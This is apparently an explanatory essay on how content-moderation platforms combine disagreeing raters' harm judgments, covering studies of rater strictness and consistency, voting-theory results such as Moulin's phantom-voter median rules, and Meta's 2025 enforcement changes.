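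Some raters may look lenient because they are careless. Someone who clicks at random on a scale from 0 to 100 averages about 50, so if careful raters average 65, the careless one will seem 15 points more lenient. If carelessness explains the leniency, weighting all raters equally makes the panel more lenient than its careful members.

### Could a ceiling effect produce the link?

Strict raters' scores have less room to vary, because no score can go above 100. In the simplest case, where a rater squeezes every score into the range from 80 to 100, the variance within each theme and the variance of the random sets shrink by roughly the same proportion, so their ratio changes little.

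A subtler form of the problem remains, because the ceiling can compress scores more in some themes than in others. Suppose there are ten prompts with severities from 1 to 10, and the five worst are all about child abuse. Two raters follow the threshold model, giving 100 to anything at or above their threshold and 0 to everything else. The strict rater has a threshold of 4 and gives all five child abuse prompts 100, so the ratio is 0. The lenient rater has a threshold of 8 and gives two of them 0 and three 100, so the ratio is about 1.3. By this measure, the lenient rater is less consistent than chance, even though neither rater has contradicted themselves.

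If a theme consisted of mild prompts, the strict rater would do worse instead. But the themes are kinds of harm, and innocent prompts are less likely to belong to one, so the measure probably favours strict raters overall. It also penalizes raters for drawing distinctions within a theme. On prompts about self-harm, a rater who separates requests for help from requests for methods gets a higher ratio than one who gives every prompt a 90.

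The 15-point cut-off, by contrast, can't have produced the 13-point gap or the correlation, because the ratio doesn't use it. It could still hide contradictions by strict raters in the paired prompts, since two scores of at least 90 can't differ by 15 points. Using a larger set of 3,000 looser pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues tried cut-offs based on the standard deviation of each rater's score differences. The share of inconsistent comparisons fell from 37% with the fixed cut-off to 31% at one standard deviation and 15% at two.

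By the counts in the paper's appendix, filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority label on 11.3% of prompts, not the 18.6% the paper reports. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of consistent raters reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters on 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, but only the first count measures the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters.

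Some flips were also inevitable, because the consistent half of the raters is the stricter half, and removing the lenient half of any pool lowers its median threshold. A platform that filtered this way would be adopting a stricter threshold, even if it thought it was only cleaning its data. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves the trained model.

Some evidence points the other way. Mishra and colleagues also examined the social media comments that Gordon's team used for jury learning. Earlier research on those comments had found that religious raters gave higher toxicity scores. Mishra and colleagues found that a higher score from these stricter raters was a weaker sign of what the rest of the crowd considered severe. This could be noise, or it could mean that religious raters have different values. Mishra and colleagues warn that measures like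 theirs can't explain why groups differ.

### Insiders and outsiders

Comparing raters by group membership tests the knowledge explanation more directly, because people who belong to the group a comment attacks may recognize insults that others miss. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) ran an early large test of this kind in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* They formed two "specialized rater pools", one of African Americans and one of LGBTQ Americans, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 news comments from the Civil Comments dataset. The researchers had picked two-thirds of these comments because they mentioned one of the two groups.

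The table shows each specialized pool's odds of giving a harsher rating, relative to the control pool's.

| Label | LGBTQ pool | African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.04 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Insult | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Profanity | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Threat | 1.22 | 1.40 |

Most of these differences are tiny. An odds ratio of 1.04 would raise a 50% chance of a toxic rating to 51%. The African American pool was stricter than the control pool about threats and more lenient about insults, so a general habit of marking harder can't explain its ratings. The pools may also have differed less than the same groups do in the general public, because raters had to pass a screening test and were shown an explanation of the right answer after each mistake.

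On individual comments, the specialized pools scored toxicity higher than the control pool about as often as they scored it lower. For each specialized pool, about 12% of comments had an average score at least one point away from the control pool's on a four-point scale. With only five raters per comment in each pool, chance could explain many of these gaps. But 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned an identity group, compared with about 49% of those with no gap. This is consistent with insiders reading comments about their own group differently, but not with their always seeing more harm.

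Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) found in *ModelCitizens* that raters from outside a group are often stricter than raters from inside it. They collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups. Three insiders and three outsiders rated each post. The posts came from a dataset of machine-written text about minorities, and a language model had added surrounding conversation to many of them. Insiders and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of posts. Two panels of three outsiders would also disagree on some posts, so group membership doesn't account for all of this disagreement.

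Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than insiders to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower ratings to posts about Asians. For Latinos, Mexicans and Muslims, outsiders missed harm about as often as they saw harm that insiders didn't. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans may have become especially sensitive about some groups, which leads outsiders to overestimate the harm.

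Raters had to say whether a post would be toxic *to the group it was about*, so outsiders were guessing how other people would react. If we take insiders as the authority on that, as Suvarna and colleagues do, the strict outsiders knew less. A platform that followed its strictest rater would then often be following someone who took offense on other people's behalf and guessed their reaction wrong.

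An insider can be quicker than an outsider to spot a real attack and still be slower to take offence at a clumsy remark. This may explain why the finding above seems to conflict with the hate speech corpus, where Black raters flagged attacks on Black people more readily than attacks on white people. The corpus study also differs in that it compared the same raters on different targets and used comments from real social media users.

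### Harm to me and harm to others

In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues at Google (2024) had about 630 people rate 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. Raters scored separately, from 0 to 4, how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought other people would find it. Mishra and colleagues later analysed these ratings.

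| Average rating | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Black raters | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| White raters | 0.77 | 1.15 |

The gap between Black and white raters was 0.43 for harm to self but only 0.20 for harm to others. The gap between women and men was 0.23 for harm to self and 0.09 for harm to others. A habit of picking higher numbers should raise scores by a similar amount on both questions, so it could explain only the part of each gap that appears on both, which is less than half of the gap for harm to self.

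Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, confirmed the narrowing with a method that uses only the order of the scores. A Black rater had a 57% chance of scoring harm to self higher than a white rater did, and a 53% chance for harm to others; 50% would mean no difference. Age made almost no difference for either kind of harm.

Raters can give different answers about harm to themselves without disagreeing. If an image that stereotypes Black women hurts a Black woman and leaves a white man unmoved, both can truthfully report what they feel. Averaging their answers, or correcting hers for strictness, wrongly treats the two reports as estimates of the same thing. When raters are asked about harm to other people, they are closer to estimating the same thing, and the groups mostly agree.

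A difference in threshold can easily look like a difference in skill. In the 2024 paper, white raters gave scores of 3 or 4 least often, but when they did, experts trained in safety policy were most likely to agree that the image was unsafe. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that white raters may be better at discerning severity. A higher threshold would produce the same result, because someone who saves the top scores for the worst images will rarely give one to an image that experts consider safe.

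Experts are not reliably stricter than other raters, either. About a quarter of the images were rated safe by most experts but unsafe by the wider pool, especially images involving stereotypes. In the DICES conversations, experts were usually stricter. An expert's strictness may depend mostly on what the written policy covers.

### How a rater's line drifts

A rater's threshold can also move without any change in knowledge or values. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some students. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, while the other students' threshold stayed the same.

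The same thing happened with judgments closer to content moderation. When threatening faces became rare, people started to see neutral faces as threatening. In another study, participants acting as an ethics board reviewed 240 research proposals and rejected more of the ambiguous ones once clearly unethical proposals became rare. In the experiments with dots, the shift still occurred when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for it. When blue dots became more common, people counted fewer shades as blue.

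A platform's raters could therefore become stricter after it removes its worst content. If everyone on the panel with thresholds of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9 lowered their threshold by 1, the majority line would fall from 5 to 4, and the line under every other *k*-of-*n* rule would also fall by 1. A Rasch model fitted only to new posts wouldn't detect a shift that all the raters share.

However, rare targets often have the opposite effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage scans. When targets were rare, people became less ready to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. This effect is very large, but small studies found the biggest shifts, which suggests that the average is too high.

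Feedback seems to explain much of the difference. Levari's participants never learned whether their answers were right. The shift towards missing rare targets was larger in studies that gave people this feedback after every trial, perhaps because they kept hearing that "nothing there" was correct. Caruso and colleagues report that adding feedback to categorization tasks like the one with dots can completely reverse the drift.

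Without feedback, the drift towards strictness is often weak outside the original tasks. *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* found only small effects in judgments of which symptoms count as mental illness. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, where people picked out cancerous blood cells, neither novices nor experts shifted significantly without feedback. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices reported fractures more readily when fractures were rare and experts when they were common, though the evidence for that contrast was weak (*p* = 0.04).

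Content raters who aren't told whether their answers were right are closer to Levari's participants. If the platform mixes in test questions and reveals the official answers, its raters may become more lenient instead. So before calling one rater stricter than another, a platform should check whether they have seen the same mix of posts. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found that an earlier batch can affect later judgments.

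### A study that could separate knowledge, habit and values

None of these studies was designed to distinguish all three explanations, but a platform could combine their methods. It could ask the same few hundred people to judge the same posts, with four additions to the study.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's posts, with at least 20 other posts between each original and its repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Researchers could then check whether consistent raters are really stricter without relying on the inconsistency ratio. Repeats reveal moods and lapses of attention, but not a steady habit of giving high scores.

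**Anchoring vignettes** are short, fixed examples that everyone scores alongside the real posts. Suppose Ana gives three vignettes scores of 3, 5 and 8, and Ben gives them 1, 3 and 6. Ana then scores a post 6 and Ben scores it 4. Both have placed it between the second and third vignettes, so they may agree about its severity and differ only in how they use the scale. Repeating the same vignettes every month would also reveal drift, including drift that all the raters share.

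The method assumes that everyone sees the vignettes in the same way, which fails if Ana knows more about the harm involved. The vignettes should therefore describe what happened. "Classmates posted this about a girl every day for a month, and she stopped going to school" leaves much less to guess than the post alone. The platform could then ask raters which posts it should have removed. Because everyone has the same facts and nobody has to pick a number, any remaining gap between raters probably reflects their values.

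Half the raters, chosen at random, would get a briefing on each post's background, such as what a coded phrase means or how members of the targeted group reacted to the post. If lenient raters who get the briefing become as strict as Ana, she probably knew something they didn't. The briefing would have to include evidence that a post was harmless as well as evidence that it was harmful, or it would push everyone towards strictness.

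The platform could record whether the people targeted by each post stopped using the site or reported distress, then check whether Ana's scores rank posts by these consequences better than Ben's do. If the posts that only Ana flags turn out to be worse than the ones nobody flags, that isn't enough to show that she sees more harm. The threshold model predicts the same result even if she knows nothing special, because those posts lie between her threshold and Ben's.

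| Test | If Ana knows more | If Ana marks harder | If Ana's values differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same posts | Same answers | Different answers if it is a mood, same if it is a steady habit | Same answers |
| Brief the raters | Gap shrinks | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Ask which vignettes to remove | Little or no gap | Little or no gap | Gap remains |
| Compare rankings with outcomes | Ana usually ranks better | Ana ranks no better | Ana ranks no better |

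The qualifier "usually" is needed because general knowledge about how much insults hurt would make Ana stricter without improving her ranking. The briefing would have to cover that kind of knowledge too.

Outcome data will be the hardest to get. If the platform removes a post at once, the post can't hurt anyone, so there is no harm to measure, and leaving dangerous posts up to see what happens would be indefensible. The platform would have to rely on posts that were already public before anyone reported them. Even perfect outcome data would not settle every disagreement. If Ana and Ben both know that one in ten people who receive a certain insult will leave the site, she may think that is reason enough to remove it, and he may not.

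## What voting theory proves about combining thresholds

When evidence can't settle whose threshold to use, a platform can still ask which ways of combining the raters' thresholds are fair and which reward raters for lying. Social choice theorists have studied both questions because a parliament choosing a tax rate faces the same problem. In both cases, people want different points on one scale, but a single point must apply to everyone.

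### Single-peaked preferences

Most of the results assume that raters have single-peaked preferences, a condition the economist Duncan Black introduced in 1948. This means that each rater has a favourite line and likes other lines less the further they are from it on either side. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the example of a politician whose favourite tax rate is 20%. It would be surprising if this politician preferred 70% to 40%.

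In the threshold model, the assumption holds for any rater who cares only about which items are removed. If a rater's threshold is 5, moving the common line further from 5 in either direction adds mistakes by that rater's standards and corrects none. The rater may prefer a line at 3 to one at 7, or the reverse, because the two lines lead to different mistakes, but the results hold either way.

### Why the median wins every vote

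Suppose the panel with thresholds of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9 votes on pairs of possible lines. A line at 5, the median threshold, beats a line at 6 by three votes to two, because the raters at 2, 4 and 5 prefer the lower line. It beats the mean threshold, 5.2, with the same three votes, and it beats a line at 4 with the votes of the raters at 5, 6 and 9. In general, the median beats any higher line because the median rater and everyone below form a majority that prefers it, and it beats any lower line because the median rater and everyone above do too.

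An option that beats every other in this way is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French philosopher who proposed that elections should choose it. Many groups don't have one. If three people rank three options *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, majorities prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. Single-peaked preferences rule out such cycles, but an even number of raters can still produce ties. If the thresholds are 2, 4, 6 and 9, no other line beats a line between 4 and 6, so the platform needs a way to choose among the lines in that range.

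The statistician Francis Galton argued for the median on these grounds in 1907. His paper "One Vote, One Value", described in Karl Pearson's biography *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, concerned juries setting damages and committees deciding how much money to grant. Galton thought each member should have equal authority, and he pointed out that a majority would reject any figure except the middle one as too low or too high. He objected that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness" (Pearson, chapter *Statistical Investigations*). *Galton's Two Papers on Voting as Robust Estimation* (Levy and Peart, 2002) connects his argument to what statisticians now call robustness, meaning that a few extreme values can't move an estimate far.

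Galton had also found a way to estimate the median without asking jurors to name a figure. In 1899 he suggested choosing two sums of money and counting how many jurors wanted less than the lower sum, more than the higher sum, or something in between. If the jurors' preferred sums follow a bell curve, those counts are enough to estimate the median.

A platform could do the same with flags on two reference items. Suppose 20% of raters flag an item with a severity of 3, and 70% flag one with a severity of 7. If the raters' thresholds follow a bell curve, the 20% point is 0.84 standard deviations below the median and the 70% point is 0.52 above it. The median threshold is therefore 0.84/(0.84 + 0.52) of the way from 3 to 7, or about 5.5.

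### Why the mean invites exaggeration

If the platform uses the mean threshold, the line is at 5.2. The rater at 2 can bring it down to 4.8 by reporting 0, and the rater at 9 can then push it back up to 5 by reporting 10. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in public budgeting, where a voter who wants a project to get 60% of the money may ask for 100%.

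A rule is strategyproof if no rater can bring the result closer to their own view by misreporting it. The median is strategyproof. If the rater at 2 reports 0, the median stays at 5, and that rater can move it only by reporting more than 5, which raises the line further above their own view. Every other *k*-of-*n* rule is strategyproof for the same reason. When removal takes two flags out of five, for example, the line is at 4. The rater at 9 would like it higher, but can move it only by reporting less than 4, which lowers it. Elkind and colleagues add that when preferences are single-peaked, groups of raters can't gain by lying together under a strategyproof rule either.

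Counting flags has the same advantage. Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, a rater can never help keep an item up by flagging it or help get it removed by passing it. A rater who cares about each item separately should therefore answer honestly. This holds even when raters disagree about categories, because each item gets its own yes-or-no vote.

Dropping extreme reports before averaging doesn't stop raters from moving the line by misreporting. If the platform drops the highest and lowest thresholds on the panel and averages the other three, the line is at 5. If the rater at 4 reports 0 instead, the platform drops the 0 and keeps the 2, and the line falls to 4.3. The strictest rater can also lower the tail mean by reporting 0.

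Correcting for strictness can create another reason to lie. A rater who badly wants one post removed could pass several milder posts that they would normally flag. The model would then estimate that the rater is lenient and, because of that, that the post they did flag is more severe.

### Moulin's theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rule is to let one person decide. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified other strategyproof rules that exist when preferences are single-peaked.

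Moulin looked for rules that are strategyproof, treat all raters equally, and are efficient, meaning that no other line would suit some rater better without suiting another worse. A rule for *n* raters has all three properties exactly when it takes the form

line = median(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁),

where the *t*'s are the thresholds that raters report and the *a*'s are numbers that the platform fixes in advance. Economists call the fixed numbers phantom voters, because they count as if they came from extra raters who never change their minds. A panel of five has four phantoms, so the line is always the fifth-lowest of nine numbers.

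Putting all the phantoms at the ends of the scale produces the *k*-of-*n* rules:

| Flags needed out of five | Phantoms at 0 | Phantoms at 10 | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strictest rater) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 (majority) | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0 | 4 | 9 |

Moulin's family therefore includes every quantile. Phantoms elsewhere on the scale give rules that counting flags can't reproduce. If a platform's current line is at 3 and it puts all four phantoms there, the line stays at 3 unless every rater's threshold is on the same side of it. If all the thresholds are above 3, the line moves up to the lowest one. This could suit a platform that doesn't want its rules to change whenever it hires new raters.

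The mean, the trimmed mean and the tail mean are not in the family. A platform has to use a median from this family if it wants to remove raters' incentive to exaggerate, treat them equally and choose efficiently.

### A strategyproof substitute for the mean

One member of the family, the uniform-phantom rule, comes close to the mean. It spaces the phantoms evenly along the scale, so with five raters and a scale from 0 to 10, they sit at 2, 4, 6 and 8. On the usual panel, this also gives a line at 5. The rule differs more from the median when raters are polarized. If three raters have thresholds of 1 and two have thresholds of 9, the median is 1, the mean is 4.2 and the uniform-phantom line is 4.

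Freeman and colleagues credit Ioannis Caragiannis and co-authors with proving that spacing the phantoms uniformly keeps the result closer to the mean in the worst case than any other arrangement. The uniform-phantom rule is also proportional. If three raters want a line at 0 and two want it at 10, the rule puts it at 4, two-fifths of the way up, while the median would put it at 0. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, show that no other strategyproof rule is proportional. The plain mean minimizes the squared distance from the raters' thresholds. They show that, among strategyproof rules, the uniform-phantom rule gives the smallest squared distance on average if thresholds are equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale.

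With honest reports, the uniform-phantom rule puts the line where the mean would fall if every rater exaggerated as much as was useful to them. On the polarized panel, the three strict raters would then report 0 and the two lenient ones 10. The mean of those reports is 4, and no rater could get a result they preferred by changing their own report.

Galton's objection still applies to this rule, because three of the five raters on that panel would vote for a line at 1 over a line at 4. The rule also depends on how the platform numbers the scale. If the platform squares every severity and divides by ten, the thresholds become 0.1 and 8.1, but the phantoms are still at 2, 4, 6 and 8. The line is still at 4, which now corresponds to an old severity of 6.3. An item with an old severity of 5 would have come down before but now stays up, although no rater has changed their mind.

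### Balinski and Laraki's result on grades

Many rating schemes use words such as "mild" and "severe", which have an order but no agreed distances between them. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki designed majority judgment, a voting method that combines such ratings by giving each candidate the median of its voters' grades. *Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) illustrates the method with a scale running from "Great" to "Terrible".

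Balinski and Laraki's result, which Jennings and colleagues derive from Moulin's formula, concerns rules that are strategyproof and treat raters equally. If the outcome must also stay the same when someone renumbers the scale without changing its order, the rule has to return the *k*-th highest grade for some fixed *k*, unless it ignores the raters altogether. This is because renumbering moves the raters' reports but not a phantom in the middle of the scale, so the two no longer match. The rule can therefore use phantoms only at the ends of the scale, where renumbering doesn't cause this mismatch.

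This version of the result applies to continuous scales, because a scale with only five grades can't be renumbered without changing the order of the grades. For short scales, Jennings and colleagues derive the same rules by requiring instead that the result rise whenever every rater gives a higher grade.

Either way, a platform that accepts these conditions has to use a *k*-of-*n* rule. The theorem doesn't determine *k*, so the platform still has to choose it, for instance by comparing how bad each kind of mistake would be.

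### Lying and carelessness are different problems

The strictest-rater rule is as strategyproof as the median, but it is far more vulnerable to careless reports. Suppose the rater at 6 reports 0 by mistake. The median falls from 5 to 4, while the strictest-rater line falls from 2 to 0, so the platform removes everything. The careless rater hasn't gained, since the line is now even further from 6. Strategyproofness guarantees only that raters can't gain by misreporting, so it doesn't protect the other four raters from this mistake.

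Under a *k*-of-*n* rule, *k* careless raters can move the threshold to the bottom of the scale, and *n* − *k* + 1 can move it to the top. On a panel of five, those numbers are one and five for the strictest-rater rule, two and four when removal takes two flags, and three and three for the majority rule, which uses the median threshold. The median is the most balanced choice for a platform that considers mistakes in both directions equally bad.

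A rule that is easy to manipulate can also limit the effect of careless ratings. With 50 raters, one careless report can move the mean threshold by at most 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but it can lower the threshold to 0 if the rule follows the strictest rater. A platform whose raters are honest but hasty might therefore be safer using the mean.

### What category disagreement changes

Suppose a platform removes a post only if it is an attack and it is severe, and three raters answer both questions:

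| | Is it an attack? | Is it severe? | Remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's judgments are inconsistent even though each rater's are consistent. Two of the three raters say the post is an attack and two say it is severe, yet two would keep it. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) presents the same pattern as a court case. Three judges must decide whether a defendant did something and whether a contract forbade it, and the defendant is liable only if both are true. Legal scholars call this pattern the doctrinal paradox.

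With the same policy and raters, the post comes down if the platform counts votes on each of the two questions and works out the decision from the results, but stays up if it counts only votes on removal.

The opposite can happen when any one kind of harm is enough for removal, as in the DICES safety ratings. If one rater sees only bias in a conversation, another sees only misinformation, and a third sees nothing wrong, a majority votes no on each harm, but two of the three raters consider the conversation unsafe.

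List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can simultaneously accept every consistent combination of answers, treat raters equally, decide each question by applying the same formula to only the votes on that question, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

### List's alignment condition

List found a condition under which raters whose own judgments are consistent will also produce consistent majority judgments. The condition, called unidimensional alignment, is that the raters can be put in a single order so that, on every question, those who say yes are all to the left or all to the right of those who say no.

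The three raters above can't do this, because each is alone on one question and would therefore have to stand at an end of the row, which has only two ends. Rater 3 alone denies that the post is an attack, Rater 2 alone denies that it is severe, and Rater 1 alone wants it removed.

If Rater 3 had answered no to both questions, the raters could line up in the order 1, 2, 3, from strictest to most lenient. The majority would then agree with Rater 2 that the post is an attack, that it isn't severe and that it should stay up, which is consistent. List proves that with an odd number of aligned raters, the majority always gives the same answers as the rater in the middle, so it is consistent if that rater is.

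Raters who differ only in threshold are always aligned, because when they are ordered by threshold, those who flag an item are all stricter than those who don't. The paradox therefore can't arise, however many items they judge. Other *k*-of-*n* rules also avoid it on such a panel, because each rule matches the same rater's flags on every item.

Alignment guarantees consistent majorities, but majorities can also be consistent without it. *Majority voting on restricted domains* (Dietrich and List, 2010) gives several weaker conditions, including some that allow raters to be ordered differently for different sets of questions. For example, Ana can be stricter about insults and Ben about threats, provided the policy doesn't combine the two topics in one decision.

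The case for the median is weaker, however, when raters set a separate line for each topic. Suppose one rater wants lines at 2 for insults and 2 for threats, a second wants 8 and 2, and a third wants 2 and 8. The median is 2 on each topic. But if raters judge a pair of lines by its straight-line distance from their favourite pair, the second and third would both prefer lines at 5 and 5, which are 4.2 points from their favourites, to the medians, which are 6 points away. Elkind and colleagues note that majority cycles can return once preferences have more than one dimension, so there may be no pair of lines that beats every other pair in a majority vote.

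### What has to be comparable across raters

The rules also differ in how much they assume about what raters mean by their answers.

| Rule | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| *k*-of-*n* on flags | Raters answer the same question about the same item |
| Median or other quantile of scores | One rater's 4 means more harm than another's 3 |
| Mean or tail mean of scores | Each point on the scale also stands for the same amount of harm, whoever gives it |
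| Uniform phantoms | As for the mean, and the ends of the scale mean the same to everyone |
| Correction for strictness | Raters order items alike and have steps of the same size, but may start from different points |
| Pairwise comparisons | Raters compare the same items |

The median assumes less about the scale than the mean does, but differences in how people use the scale can still distort it. Balinski and Laraki's result covers only renumbering the scale in the same way for everyone. Suppose three raters would all keep a post, but two of them habitually use the top half of a ten-point scale and give it a 6, while the third gives it a 3. The median is 6, so with a cutoff of 5 the post would be removed even though nobody wanted that. Asking each rater whether to remove the post avoids the problem, because raters then apply their own cutoffs.

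Justifying a rule can require more information than applying it. The strictest-rater rule uses only flags. The maximin argument for it is that the platform should protect whoever would be worst off. To know who that is, the platform must compare how much a post hurts one person with how much removing it hurts another, and flags don't contain that information.

### Raters with no stake in the outcome

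Strategyproofness is valuable only if raters care where the line falls. A crowdworker who is paid by the item and will never use the platform has little reason to exaggerate and a stronger reason to hurry. For a panel of such workers, a rule's robustness to careless answers may matter more than its strategyproofness.

Pay can also give raters a reason to lie that Moulin's theorem doesn't cover. If a platform rewards raters for agreeing with the majority, their best answer is whatever they expect the others to say, so a rater with an unusually low threshold will do better by hiding it. The median answer then shows where raters think the typical threshold is, which may differ from their own thresholds.

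Other raters have a lot at stake. Laraki and Varloot observe that most research on pooling experts' opinions assumes honest reporting, and point to the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration, where conflicts of interest have caused several controversies. In content moderation, advocacy groups and users who report posts may care strongly about the outcome. A strategyproof rule gives them no reason to misstate their thresholds, but it can't stop someone from using several accounts to vote more than once.

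### When preferences are not single-peaked

Some raters would be equally happy with any line within a range. *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (Lederer, 2025) extends the median to such cases by replacing each range with its two ends and taking the median of all the ends. Suppose the raters on the usual panel report ranges of 1 to 3, 3 to 5, exactly 5, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10. The middle two of the ten ends are both 5, so the line is at 5. This rule is also strategyproof if raters are indifferent between lines within their range and never like a line more as it moves further outside that range.

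A rater who dislikes compromise can leave majority voting without a winner. Someone might want a platform to remove very little, but think that if it removes anything, it should be strict, because users will assume it approves of whatever it leaves up. This rater ranks a lenient line first, a strict line second and a moderate line last. Suppose a second rater ranks them strict, moderate, lenient, and a third ranks them moderate, lenient, strict. Majorities then prefer strict to moderate, moderate to lenient and lenient to strict, so no line beats both of the others.

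If every rater had a least favourite line and liked other lines more the further they were from it, their preferences would be single-caved, the reverse of single-peaked. Elkind and colleagues give the example of siting a polluting factory, which everyone wants as far from home as possible. For such preferences, a strategyproof rule can choose only between the two ends of the scale, so a platform would have to remove everything or nothing.

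## What a higher or lower line costs in content moderation

Voting theory supports *k*-of-*n* rules, but the platform still has to choose *k*. That choice mainly affects the balance between missed harm and wrongful removal, so it should depend on how often each error happens and how serious it is.

Since late 2024, Meta and YouTube have begun to leave more content up, while the AI company Anthropic has deliberately made some of its models' safeguards strict.

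### How bad a post is and how sure the platform is

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced two changes to the automated filters on Facebook and Instagram in January 2025. The filters had scanned for any violation of Meta's rules, but would now look only for illegal and severe violations. Meta would act on milder ones only after someone reported them. It would also require "much higher confidence" before the filters took down a post. Zuckerberg called this a tradeoff and said Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

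Limiting the filters to severe violations changes how bad a post must be for them to remove it, and requiring more confidence changes how likely the post must be to break a rule. Suppose a filter assigns a 99% probability that one post is a petty insult, and a 70% probability that another is a death threat and not a song lyric. Under the new severity limit, the filter leaves the insult up, even at 99%. If Meta also raises the required confidence from 60% to 90%, the possible death threat stays up too, even though a real one would be severe.

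Mild violations still break Meta's rules, but Meta now reviews them only if a user reports them. In effect, the people who happen to see a post are its raters, and one report from any of them is enough. Someone who sees an insult aimed at a classmate will probably object, but a slur in a group whose members all enjoy slurs may go unreported.

Counting flags mixes severity with confidence. If three of five raters flag a post, it may be a mild insult that only the three strictest reject, or a possible threat that three take literally and two take as a joke. Raising the removal threshold *k* from three flags to four keeps both posts up. A platform that wants to keep the insult up but remove the threat would need a different *k* for each kind of harm.

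### Did Meta make fewer mistakes or just fewer removals?

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. By the end of March 2025, it had halved its mistakes in the United States. It had switched off automated systems that were wrong too often, required others to be more confident before acting, and added layers of review in some cases. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction in mistakes at more than 75%.

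But a platform that removes less will make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgment doesn't improve, as Social Media Today pointed out. Meta's removals fell by as much as 50% in early 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Whether this was a good trade-off depends on how far removals fell. Suppose Meta started with 1,000 removals, of which 150 were mistakes, and halved the mistakes to 75.

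| Removals afterwards | Correct removals given up | Given up per mistake avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 25 | 0.3 |
| 750 | 175 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 425 | 5.7 |

In the last row, 15% of removals are still mistakes, so the system is no more accurate than before. That change would be worthwhile only if a wrongful removal were at least 5.7 times as bad as leaving up one of the violations Meta stopped removing. This is possible, since many of those violations were mild. We can't tell which row is closest to the truth, because the figure for the halving of mistakes covers only the United States and removals fell by different amounts for different types of content.

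Meta later began to publish its precision, the percentage of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives worldwide figures of more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By mid-2026, they were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Mistakes therefore seem to have fallen from between 10% and 20% of removals to 8% or 9%, although the 2024 estimate was rough and left out actions against large spam attacks.

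Precision doesn't measure missed harm. A platform that removed only one obvious death threat a year would have 100% precision. A removal also counts as correct whenever the post broke the platform's own rules. If the platform drew its line at 2, removing a post at 3 would count as correct, although four of the five raters on the panel with thresholds of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9 would have kept it. Precision can therefore show whether moderators apply the line accurately, but not whether the line is in the right place.

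### Bullying and violent content after the change

Meta measures missed harm by prevalence, the share of all content views that are views of violating material. Bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views in late 2024 to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, or about one extra view in every 10,000. Meta attributed the rise to a spike in March.

Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose much more. The table includes figures from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and the other reports.

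| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | rose again | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
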